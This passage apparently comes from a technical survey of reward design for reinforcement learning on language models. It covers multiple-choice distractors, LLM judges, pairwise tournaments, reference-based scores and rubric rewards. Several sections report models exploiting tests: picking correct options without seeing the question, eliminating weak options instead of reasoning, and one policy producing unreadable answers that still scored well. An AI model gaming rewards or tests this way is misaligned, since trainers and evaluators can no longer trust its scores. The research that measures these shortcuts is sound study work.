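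Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, measured how often right answers came with flawed reasoning. They trained models on knowledge and medical questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 assessed the reasoning, and people checked its assessments. With two options per question, 24.1% of the sampled responses were right despite flawed reasoning, compared with 9.5% with ten options.

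Models partly learn the format of their training questions, which complicates adding options. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of options, models generally did best on tests with the same number as in training. On a ten-option test, a Llama model scored 58.61% after training with ten options and 52.44% after training with two. The format changes much more when a policy trained on pairs has to write a poem.

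### Shortcuts through the options

Random guessing is only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues express the chance of choosing the right option despite flawed reasoning as

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{flawed}) = (1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is how strongly the model prefers the right option for other reasons, such as the wrong ones being obviously bad. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.6, the chance of choosing the right option is 42.5% with four options and 35% with ten. Adding options reduces only the contribution from guessing. Eliminating bad options is also a greater concern than lucky guessing, because it works repeatedly and the policy can learn it.

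The options alone can give away the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where ten options make chance 10%. On the older MMLU, which has four options, it scored 39%, much closer to the chance level of 25%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and the researchers suspect that model-written wrong options make such shortcuts easier to find.

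This shows that clues exist, but not that a model relies on them when it can also read the question. Some evidence suggests that models that reason at length are better at using them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that, when shown only the options, every reasoning model it tested did better than any non-reasoning model, with one scoring 13 points above chance.

But some of this success comes from real skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options. Models sometimes picked a number because it looked messy, but more often they recalled relevant facts or tried to infer the missing question. When they tried to infer the question on a school science test, they had guessed the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those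 they answered incorrectly. The paper treats the written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer.

These studies used factual questions. For writing, shortcuts can't be sharply separated from judgements of quality. A reader can often tell which of two poems is better without knowing the prompt, but always preferring the longer one would be a shortcut. Lee and colleagues built pairs that offer some protection. Each answer suits one of the system messages, so if the preferred message is picked at random, the answers alone shouldn't reveal the key.

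### Writing better wrong answers

The choice of distractors can greatly affect training. Guo and colleagues cut each question down to the correct answer and one distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when answering incorrectly. A Qwen model trained with the strongest distractors later scored 46.98% on the ten-option test, compared with 39.87% when trained with the weakest. Weak distractors also led to shorter responses, and the policy soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal.

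They then had a model write new distractors, kept those that fooled the policy more often than the old ones, and repeated this for seven rounds. Compared with training on the original options, training on the improved questions raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.89% to 42.62% for one model and from 49.45% to 51.90% for another. The improved questions also worked slightly better on average than removing the options and asking for a short answer.

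*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) creates multiple-choice questions from ordinary text. GPT-5 removes an important passage from a text such as a mathematical proof and writes plausible but wrong replacements, and the policy has to pick the original. With three options, most questions were too easy because the policy looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine, the policy answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so most questions provided a usable reward. When the policy had to write the missing passage itself and a judge compared it with the original, it failed every attempt on over 83% of the questions, which left most of them without a usable reward. It failed largely because it ignored the instruction and solved the whole problem from scratch.

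Harder distractors can be correct. When Guo and colleagues generated new options for 5,000 medical questions, 4.4% of the questions had at least one candidate that matched the correct answer. For example, a model offered thiamine as a distractor when the correct answer was vitamin B1. A check for equivalent meaning caught these cases.

That check wouldn't work for wedding speeches. A better rejected speech is a stronger distractor, but at some point it is as good as the preferred one. A trainer who selects the hardest pairs will therefore also select many with doubtful labels. Keeping only obvious pairs makes the labels more reliable but leaves the policy with little to learn.

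### From recognising to writing

Experiments in mathematics suggest that learning to recognise good answers can improve a model's own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used GRPO to train three small models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They compared these with models trained in the usual way to solve problems. On six maths benchmarks, the judging-only models solved about as many problems:

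| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

After training to judge solutions, the largest model also needed only about a quarter as many tokens to solve a problem. Training to solve problems improved judging less reliably. The smallest model barely changed, the middle one got worse and the largest improved. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) combined the two, training first for judging and then for solving, and reported better maths accuracy with answers about 42% shorter.

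However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, a 2025 paper on reward models, proves that a model can learn to verify answers accurately while remaining unable to produce them. Its experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A model with a billion parameters learned to recognise valid routes but not to generate them. Training a model to judge answers may improve the answers it writes mainly when it can already produce good ones some of the time.

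The maths experiments also differ from preference training in ways that probably help. Chen and colleagues labelled solutions from the current policy by comparing each final answer with a known correct one, so the policy learned to spot its own mistakes. VMR-RLVR takes its answers from existing datasets and labels them by preference. *Golden Goose* shows that multiple-choice training can improve results on tests that mostly aren't multiple-choice, but Lu and colleagues mixed their questions with ordinary maths, code and science problems, so the policy was still trained to write full solutions.

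For writing, the main evidence is the 1.75-point gain on matched prompts, which the reward-model term may have helped produce. Zhang and colleagues also compare two models' plans for a poem about missed classes that had to end by asking for a refund. The plan from the model trained only with the reward model included a section about money, while the VMR-RLVR model's plan treated the request as being about regret and built up to the final line. The researchers chose this single example, but it shows how practice at comparing answers might improve a plan.

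A policy trained on pairs can learn only the differences that the pairs contain. If both speeches in every pair are full of clichés, the policy can earn full reward by always choosing the less clichéd one, without ever seeing a good speech.

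## Rewards from a model that judges free-form answers

A judge can score speeches the policy writes, so the policy is trained to write speeches instead of choosing between two existing ones. The judge receives the user's prompt, one or more answers, and instructions on what to look for. Trainers may add a reference answer or a stated preference, such as "no jokes about the groom's first marriage". The judge usually writes a short critique followed by a score or the name of a winner, and a program extracts that result and turns it into a reward for GRPO.

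The program can fail to extract a score from the judge's reply. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a basic version in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and the program substitutes a 5 if it finds no readable score. If seven speeches get a 7 and the judge's reply about the eighth is unreadable, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give the only rejected answer in a group of eight, although there may be nothing wrong with the speech.

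### One score for each answer

In the simplest design, the judge scores each answer separately on an absolute scale, so eight rollouts take eight judge calls. This works badly when the answers are similar. Suppose the policy writes eight poems about an optimistic goldfish and the judge gives each one 7 out of 10. The group then provides no learning signal, even if most readers would prefer the same poem.

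Small differences between scores may be random. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge score the same group of answers several times. In their example, one answer's score varied between repetitions about as much as the scores varied between answers. They argue that this problem gets worse during training, because the answers become more alike and their scores bunch together (between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, for instance). GRPO's standard-deviation scaling then magnifies the noise.

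*Thomson* (2026), a report on training large models, describes screening for this problem before training by comparing how much scores vary between answers with how much they vary when the judge scores the same answer again. This check detects random errors but would miss a consistent bias, such as adding 2 points for length.

Comparing answers directly seems to be less noisy than giving each an absolute score. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) used one model to judge creative writing both ways, and estimated that ranking answers by their absolute scores was 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them in pairs. The estimate for absolute scores includes the effect of scores bunching together as well as random error. The human annotators who supplied the correct rankings agreed with one another 81.5% of the time, so some of those rankings were debatable.

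### Comparison with a reference text

Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* that models improved more when the judge had a high-quality reference answer to compare responses against.

A much smaller model can also make the comparison. PrefBERT, which Li and colleagues built for GRPO, has 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the rollout, but not the prompt, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its training data were about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5. Each rollout needs one pass through this small scorer, and no calls to a large judge. Li and colleagues compared it with other rewards on explanations, general instructions and long-form writing, and had GPT-4 rate the trained models' answers from 1 to 5:

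| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRPO with a reward model 20 times as large | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore measures how similar their words are in meaning. Training on either made the models worse. PrefBERT nearly matched the large reward model. Policies trained with the large model also wrote longer answers, which may have inflated GPT-4's ratings. Imitating the references hurt the larger policy most, probably because many of them came from Reddit users or an older OpenAI model. The references were still good enough to compare answers against.

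PrefBERT needs a reference for every prompt, and like the older measures it may undervalue a good answer that takes a different approach.

RLVRR, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, takes the judge out of the training loop. Before training, GPT-4o-mini picks out the key points of each reference answer and a few keywords for each point. It also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary software averages a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

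$$\frac{\text{length of the longest keyword sequence that both texts share in order}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}.$$

If the reference has "soak, simmer, season" and the rollout has "simmer, soak, season", two keywords match in order and the score is 2/3. A rollout that has all three in order but repeats "season" gets 3/4, so keyword stuffing lowers the score. For each key point, the software takes the best score among three references, then averages these scores over all the key points.

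RLVRR makes no judge calls during training and takes only 0.71% more computation than assigning random rewards. On five benchmarks of chat and instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 39.8 with RLVRR, 37.3 with a reward model and 37.2 with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data reached 38.5. RLVRR beat the reward model by 4.6 points on the instruction-following test IFEval but by only 0.8 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, as one would expect from a reward made of keywords and format checks. Such a reward is much less suitable for the goldfish poem, which could be excellent without containing any of the reference's keywords.

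### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods from 2025, score the policy's reasoning without a judge. After the policy writes its reasoning, software calculates the probability that the policy would write the reference answer next. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, "77" is almost certain after sound reasoning but unlikely after poor reasoning, so the probability is a reasonable measure of the reasoning.

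Good reasoning about a poem can lead to many different poems. Even if it raised the probability of every token in a 100-token reference poem to 0.5, the probability of the whole poem would be $0.5^{100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. Averaging the token probabilities avoids tiny numbers, but the reward still measures how well the policy predicts one poet's words, so a plan for a better poem on a different theme would lower the reward.

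Jiang and colleagues point out that the experiments with both methods used reference answers of only about ten words. When they used RLPR to train a 7-billion-parameter base model on open-ended tasks, it averaged 36.7, slightly below the 37.3 it reached with the reward model and barely above the 36.3 from supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The small gain over supervised fine-tuning makes sense, since rewarding the policy for predicting a text is close to training it to copy the text. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* extends the idea to long answers such as mathematical proofs, but these are either valid or invalid, unlike poems.

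### Comparisons between rollouts

The judge could instead compare the eight goldfish poems in pairs. There are 28 pairs, and each poem's reward would be the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. If the results form a clear order, from seven wins down to none, the advantages run in equal steps from 1.53 to −1.53, which is a strong signal from a group that gave none when the judge scored the poems separately.

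The wins may reflect differences in quality that a 10-point scale was too coarse to show, or only the judge's preferences. If four of the poems rhyme and the judge always prefers rhyme, those four rank highest. Their average advantage is 0.87, compared with −0.87 for the others, and over many prompts the policy learns to rhyme. Picking winners by coin flip would usually produce advantages of the same overall size, so a single group's results don't show whether the judge's choices reflect quality, an unrelated preference or chance.

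*Writing-Zero* was an early use of pairwise judging for writing. It picks one rollout at random and compares the rest of the group with it, so a group of 16 needs about 15 judge calls. The judge writes criteria for the task, a critique and a score for each of the two rollouts. A rollout gets an advantage of 1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, with no further scaling. If 13 or more of the 16 verdicts are the same, training skips the group, because the chosen rollout was probably unusually good or bad.

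The researchers trained a base model this way and compared it with one trained by GRPO on a conventional reward model. On their own writing test, scored by a separate reward model, pairwise judging raised the base model's score from 1.23 to 3.84, while the conventional reward raised it to 2.83. The conventional run's answers became largely unreadable, yet they scored higher on the public benchmark WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29). When both methods started from a model that could already write well, the gap on the researchers' test was much smaller, with 3.93 for pairwise judging and 3.69 for the conventional reward. People who compared these two stronger models on 166 prompts preferred the pairwise one 28 times and the other 18 times, and rated the rest equal, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

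Comparing each answer with a single random opponent makes the reward partly a matter of luck, since a mediocre poem wins if its opponent is worse. Comparing every pair removes that luck, but takes 28 comparisons for 8 rollouts and 120 for 16. To limit the number of comparisons, *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used groups of four, with the policy as its own judge. It collected four judgements for each of the six pairs, or 24 per group, and swapped the order of the two answers in half of them, because judges often favour an answer for its position. It also ignored comparisons between answers of very different lengths. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, while the best of the other self-training methods reached 54.7%.

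Tournaments are another way to reduce the number of comparisons. ArenaRL first compares each rollout with the answer the policy gives when it always chooses the most probable token. It uses the results to seed a knockout tournament so the best answers don't meet in the first round. On travel planning with groups of eight, this took 14 comparisons and led to a win rate of 32.5% against a fixed set of baseline answers. Comparing all 28 pairs gave 32.9%, and stopping after the seven seeding comparisons gave 27.8%. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so each comparison takes two calls.

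With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached 41.8% on the same task, while GRPO with absolute scores reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. Some of the difference may come from extra information, because Zhang and colleagues gave the pairwise judge the policy's reasoning and its use of search tools but gave the absolute judge only the final answer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, made a fairer comparison. They trained a policy to write research reports, keeping the judge, the data and the groups of eight the same, and changed only how the judge's verdicts became rewards. The policy scored 32.13 before training. In the table, a repeated knockout is a series of tournaments among the same eight reports, with new random pairings each time:

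| Reward | Judge calls per group | Hours for first pass through the data | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute scores (average of five versions) | 8 | 11.5 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockout, 2 repeats | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Knockout, 3 repeats | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Knockout, 4 repeats | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

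Comparisons generally did better than absolute scores, but the detailed results are unreliable. Three repeats were the best choice after the first pass but the worst of the knockouts after the second. Each figure comes from one training run, and the same model judged the outputs in both training and the final evaluation. The methods using absolute scores also varied widely around their average. GDPO, which normalises each criterion separately, reached 50.71 after the second pass, about the same as comparing all pairs. Ordinary GRPO with one overall score per report rose to 38.60 and then fell to 32.14, almost exactly its starting score.

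The number of calls is also a poor guide to training time. A single knockout needs seven calls, one fewer than absolute scoring, but training took 59.7 hours with the knockout and 11.5 with absolute scoring. Each knockout call processes two long reports instead of one, and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones. A judge could rank the whole group in one call, but *EvoRS* (2026) warns that the ranking may then depend on the order of the answers and on which other answers are in the group.

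### Comparison with a fixed, ranked set of references

Win rates within a group don't show whether the policy is improving, because its opponents improve with it. *Tournament Style RL*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), keeps the opponents fixed. Before training, the researchers collect and rank a small set of reference answers that range from poor to good. The judge compares each rollout with every reference, and the rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

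With five references, for example, eight rollouts would need 40 judge calls, while comparing every pair would take 28. But the number of calls grows only in proportion to the group's size, so 16 rollouts would need 80 calls instead of 120. One mistaken verdict would change a rollout's reward by only a fifth and would not affect the other rollouts' rewards. The researchers report better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs without knowing their source agreed.

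Fixed references bring back the problem of ties. If all eight goldfish poems beat three of the five references, each gets 0.6 and the policy again learns nothing. References can also be too weak or too strong. *Writing-RL* (2025), which compared each rollout with a single reference, found that the policy soon beat weak references almost every time and stopped improving. The strongest references made early wins so rare that training became unstable. Using references that range from poor to good should help with both problems, at least until the policy can beat the best of them.

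### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

*Writing-Zero* trained a better policy with its pairwise judge than with a conventional reward model, even though the judge was less accurate. The judge matched the recorded preference in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and the reward model in 64.7%, while guessing would give 50%. The pairwise judge was also used with a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect.

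In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues used GRPO throughout to train two small policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Two judges, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, checked the answers against lists of criteria. Each judge either marked a criterion as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. A larger model then graded the trained policies on four tests, which gave eight comparisons per judge.

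With both judges, the more accurate format (ratings or true/false verdicts) usually trained the worse policy. Ratings from the 20-billion-parameter judge were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings but trained a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings from the smaller judge were more accurate than its verdicts in three of four settings but trained a better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

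Ties are a likely reason. If a judge correctly marks all eight answers "true", GRPO gets no training signal from them. A judge that rates the same answers from 6 to 9 does provide a signal, even if it makes more mistakes about which answers pass. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in every setting, but that alone didn't guarantee better training, since this was also true of the smaller judge. Finer scores probably help only if the judge can make finer distinctions.

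The judge's accuracy still mattered elsewhere in the study. Asking a judge to check all the criteria in one call made it less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and the resulting policies were worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. The larger judge trained a better policy than the smaller one in 15 of 16 matched comparisons, although the model that graded the policies is from the same family as the larger judge and may have similar biases. Most of these differences were small. With the larger judge, switching to ratings usually changed the test score by less than 0.02, while the policies' scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.6.

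These results provide little evidence about whether the judges agree with people. Zhang and colleagues defined accuracy as agreement with the majority of three stronger models, and their medical and scientific criteria leave less room for taste than judging a poem does. Direct evidence is scarce partly because each judge tested needs its own training run. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids these runs by having each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a knockout tournament, then checking the quality of the winners. This is closer to what GRPO needs than accuracy on unrelated pairs, but the policy never changes in response to the judge. A judge that favors rhyme could do well on this test, because the best of eight poems may happen to rhyme, and still train a policy to write only rhyming poems.

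## Rewards from rubrics and checklists

A rubric is a set of weighted criteria chosen in advance, so the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as a good response. For a wedding speech, the criteria might include whether it tells a story about the couple and whether it ends with a toast. An expert or a language model normally writes a separate rubric for each prompt before training starts. During training, the judge marks each rollout against the criteria, and a formula turns the marks into a single reward. Some papers call a rubric a checklist, especially when every item is a yes-or-no question.

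### From marks to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weight that an answer earns by the total weight available. If $D$ is the set of desirable criteria and $P$ the set of pitfalls (things a good answer avoids), the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j\in D} w_j m_j + \sum_{k\in P} w_k (1-m_k)}{\sum_{j\in D} w_j + \sum_{k\in P} w_k}.$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, and $m$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion or commits the pitfall, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for wedding speeches has three desirable criteria and one pitfall:

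| Speech | Story about the couple (5) | Toast (3) | Under five minutes (2) | Joke about the groom's first marriage (pitfall, 4) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | No | Yes | No | 11/14, or 0.79 |
| Second | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10/14, or 0.71 |

The first speech gets the higher reward because avoiding the joke is worth 4 points and the toast only 3. If the trainer had made avoiding the joke worth 2 points, the rewards would have been 9/12 and 10/12, and GRPO would have reinforced the speech with the joke.

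HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, uses a different convention. It subtracts points for pitfalls, divides by the desirable points only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) adopts this convention for training. Under it, the two speeches get 0.7 and 0.6. The change makes almost no difference to GRPO. Unless the limit applies, the earlier reward on this prompt equals the HealthBench reward times 10/14, plus 4/14, so standard-deviation scaling gives the same advantages. The limit matters for very poor speeches. One that includes the joke and has no merit except being short has −2 points, and a long one has −4. Both get 0 under the HealthBench convention, so the policy can't learn that the shorter one is slightly better.

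Because GRPO compares answers only within a group, a criterion's weight has no effect when every answer in the group gets the same mark on that criterion. If all eight speeches tell a story about the couple and differ only in whether they run under five minutes, the 2-point length criterion determines every advantage.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that fixed points reflect how much a criterion should count, and not how well it separates the current rollouts. Different sets of marks can also add up to the same total, as a story alone (5) does with a toast plus brevity (3 + 2). They borrow a model from educational testing, in which an answer of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

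$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and the marks are then evidence about $\theta$. The approach assumes all criteria reflect one underlying quality. That may hold for a medical explanation, but the criteria for a speech can conflict, since being less tactful can make it funnier.

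### One overall mark or separate marks

The judge can also weight the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues compared this approach with fixed weights. In the fixed-weight design, GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion separately, and a formula combined the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the other design, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. The single mark gave the best results overall. They consider fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but easier to inspect.

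Their other tests suggest that the exact weights matter less than the range of criteria. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised this to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

The researchers suspect that the pitfalls made no difference because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may have contributed. One published pitfall describes a fault (the answer "does not mention" a risk), while another describes the absence of a fault (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). If the scoring treats "met" the same way for both, it rewards the fault in one of them.

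Scoring each criterion separately requires more judge calls. With eight rollouts and ten criteria, it takes 80 calls, compared with eight for overall marks. In Ye and colleagues' first experiments, with about 11 criteria per prompt and four rollouts, scoring took 70–80% of the time in each training step, even though the judge had as many processors as the policy. Checking all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but in Zhang and colleagues' medical and scientific experiments it usually made the judge less accurate.

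### Experts, models and reference answers

Experts can write the criteria, as doctors did for HealthBench, but this is slow and expensive. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had OpenAI models write most of their rubrics. The model saw the question and a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. To find out how much each ingredient helped, they trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on the 1,000 others:

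| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge sees only the prompt and answer | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |
| GRPO, rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than showing the judge the reference itself, although the paper describes even this weakest rubric as significantly better. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points and worked at least as well as the doctors' rubrics. HealthBench grades answers against doctors' criteria of the same kind, so its scores favour policies trained to satisfy such lists.

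Without a reference, the choice of rubric-writing model mattered only moderately. Policies scored from 31.1% to 34.2% across six models, and the largest models didn't always do best.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four criteria for every prompt, including correctness and conciseness, and the policy did worse than with rubrics written for each prompt. A generic list leaves out details specific to a prompt, such as a groom's first marriage.

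People still seem to catch things that models miss. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three models with a version revised by people, and found that the revised version was generally stricter. Under GRPO, a stricter rubric helps only if it gives the rollouts in a group different scores. All eight speeches may meet a criterion such as "is respectful", while five may meet "does not embarrass anyone by name".

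Small experiments with expert criteria have produced small gains. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts, each with about seven expert criteria. The average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers also used those 81 prompts to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates the gain. Answers became a third shorter, so rubric rewards don't always make answers longer.

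### Criteria drawn from flawed answers

A model that sees only the request tends to write a checklist that repeats it. To avoid this, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had four small models answer each of 130,000 real requests to chatbots, which produced answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and rated its importance from 0 to 100.

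The same large model acted as the judge. It scored each answer 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise. Where code could check a question exactly (such as whether a text contains a given word), they averaged the judge's score with the program's result. They also added a general question about staying on topic and matching the expected tone to every checklist, because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

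A checklist can prevent gross errors by a judge. When the large model gave overall scores for Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With two checklist questions, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. The program, which checked only whether the text was in Spanish, gave both 100.

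Viswanathan and colleagues trained with DPO, not GRPO. They sampled two answers per prompt and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. The first two tests below measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length:

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
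| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only reward that helped on every benchmark in the study, but the reward model did much better on ordinary chat, probably because a request for a chatty reply gives a checklist less to check than a request with six explicit constraints. Checklists that a model wrote from the request alone scored 72.8 on FollowBench, so about two thirds of the gain on that benchmark depended on showing the model flawed answers first.

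### Splitting broad criteria and testing narrow ones

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used rubrics it had written from the prompt alone.

Their remedy, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with eight sample answers from strong models. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "gives useful advice" might become "names a specific dish" and "says how long it takes". The procedure discards any criterion that favours an answer from a small Llama model over one from GPT-4o, and any that largely repeats another. It stops after 15 rejections. By then, the average rubric has grown from about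 7 criteria to 20.

Overlap between criteria still matters, because three criteria that all reward detail count it three times. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate that falls as the following ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

The vector $\mu$ measures how reliably each criterion favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the criteria's errors vary together. Because $\mu$ is unknown without correct labels, the method uses only $\Sigma$, estimated from unlabelled answers, and sets the weights to $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If two criteria each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, each gets a weight of about 0.75 instead of 1, which reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights that a model chose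 and 73.3% with the weights from this formula.

They then trained two small policies with Dr. GRPO on 4,000 chatbot requests. The training reward rose by 150–160% for the first and 55–60% for the second, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages don't show how much the answers improved, because each method's reward came from its own rubrics, and rubrics with narrow criteria leave more room to improve. The separate benchmarks are better evidence. On HealthBench's hardest prompts, the first policy gained 16.0 points for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy.

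The procedure suits some tasks better than others. If only two of eight good goldfish poems meet a criterion, the criterion may describe a peculiarity of those two poems, such as a mention of sunlight. Discarding criteria that favour the small model's answer also assumes that GPT-4o wrote the better poem.

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test whether each criterion in a rubric is necessary. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits it as little as possible to comply. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited version, they discard the criterion. For example, a rubric for a question about prime numbers might require two separate reasoning steps, but a good one-step answer shows that this isn't needed. A criterion must also pass the reverse test, in which the model starts with an answer that complies and edits it to violate the criterion.

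In this study, recursive decomposition with equal weights averaged 71.6% accuracy over nine tests, barely above the 71.1% from a plain request for a rubric, while the new method reached 79.2%. The researchers also trained policies with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 29.1 to 31.9 with plain rubrics and to 38.5 with tested ones. Better rubrics helped a newer 4-billion-parameter model less, with its score rising from 40.2 to 42.2 with plain rubrics and to 44.0 with tested ones.

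### A new rubric for each comparison

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists the main differences between two answers and writes weighted criteria about those differences. It scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and software takes the weighted average. General principles, which the researchers refined against human preferences, limit which criteria the judge may choose. Exact checks, such as whether an answer meets a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount.

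For training, they compare each rollout with one randomly chosen member of its group, as *Writing-Zero* does, so the criteria can vary within a group. One speech may gain points for being funnier than the chosen speech and another for being better organised, but GRPO compares the two totals as if they measured the same thing.

With the same starting model and data, the average over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when the judge scored answers separately using the same principles, and 71.3 with pairwise rubrics. Most of the improvement over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model grades creative writing. That score rose from 43.8 to 54.4, while the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. These results are weak evidence about whether the policy writes better.

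### Rubrics that change during training

Most rubrics are static, meaning they don't change during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses over 10,000 static rubrics and about 5,000 training samples. A static rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves, because more rollouts meet every criterion and get the same reward. It also can't penalise bad behaviour that the policy develops later.

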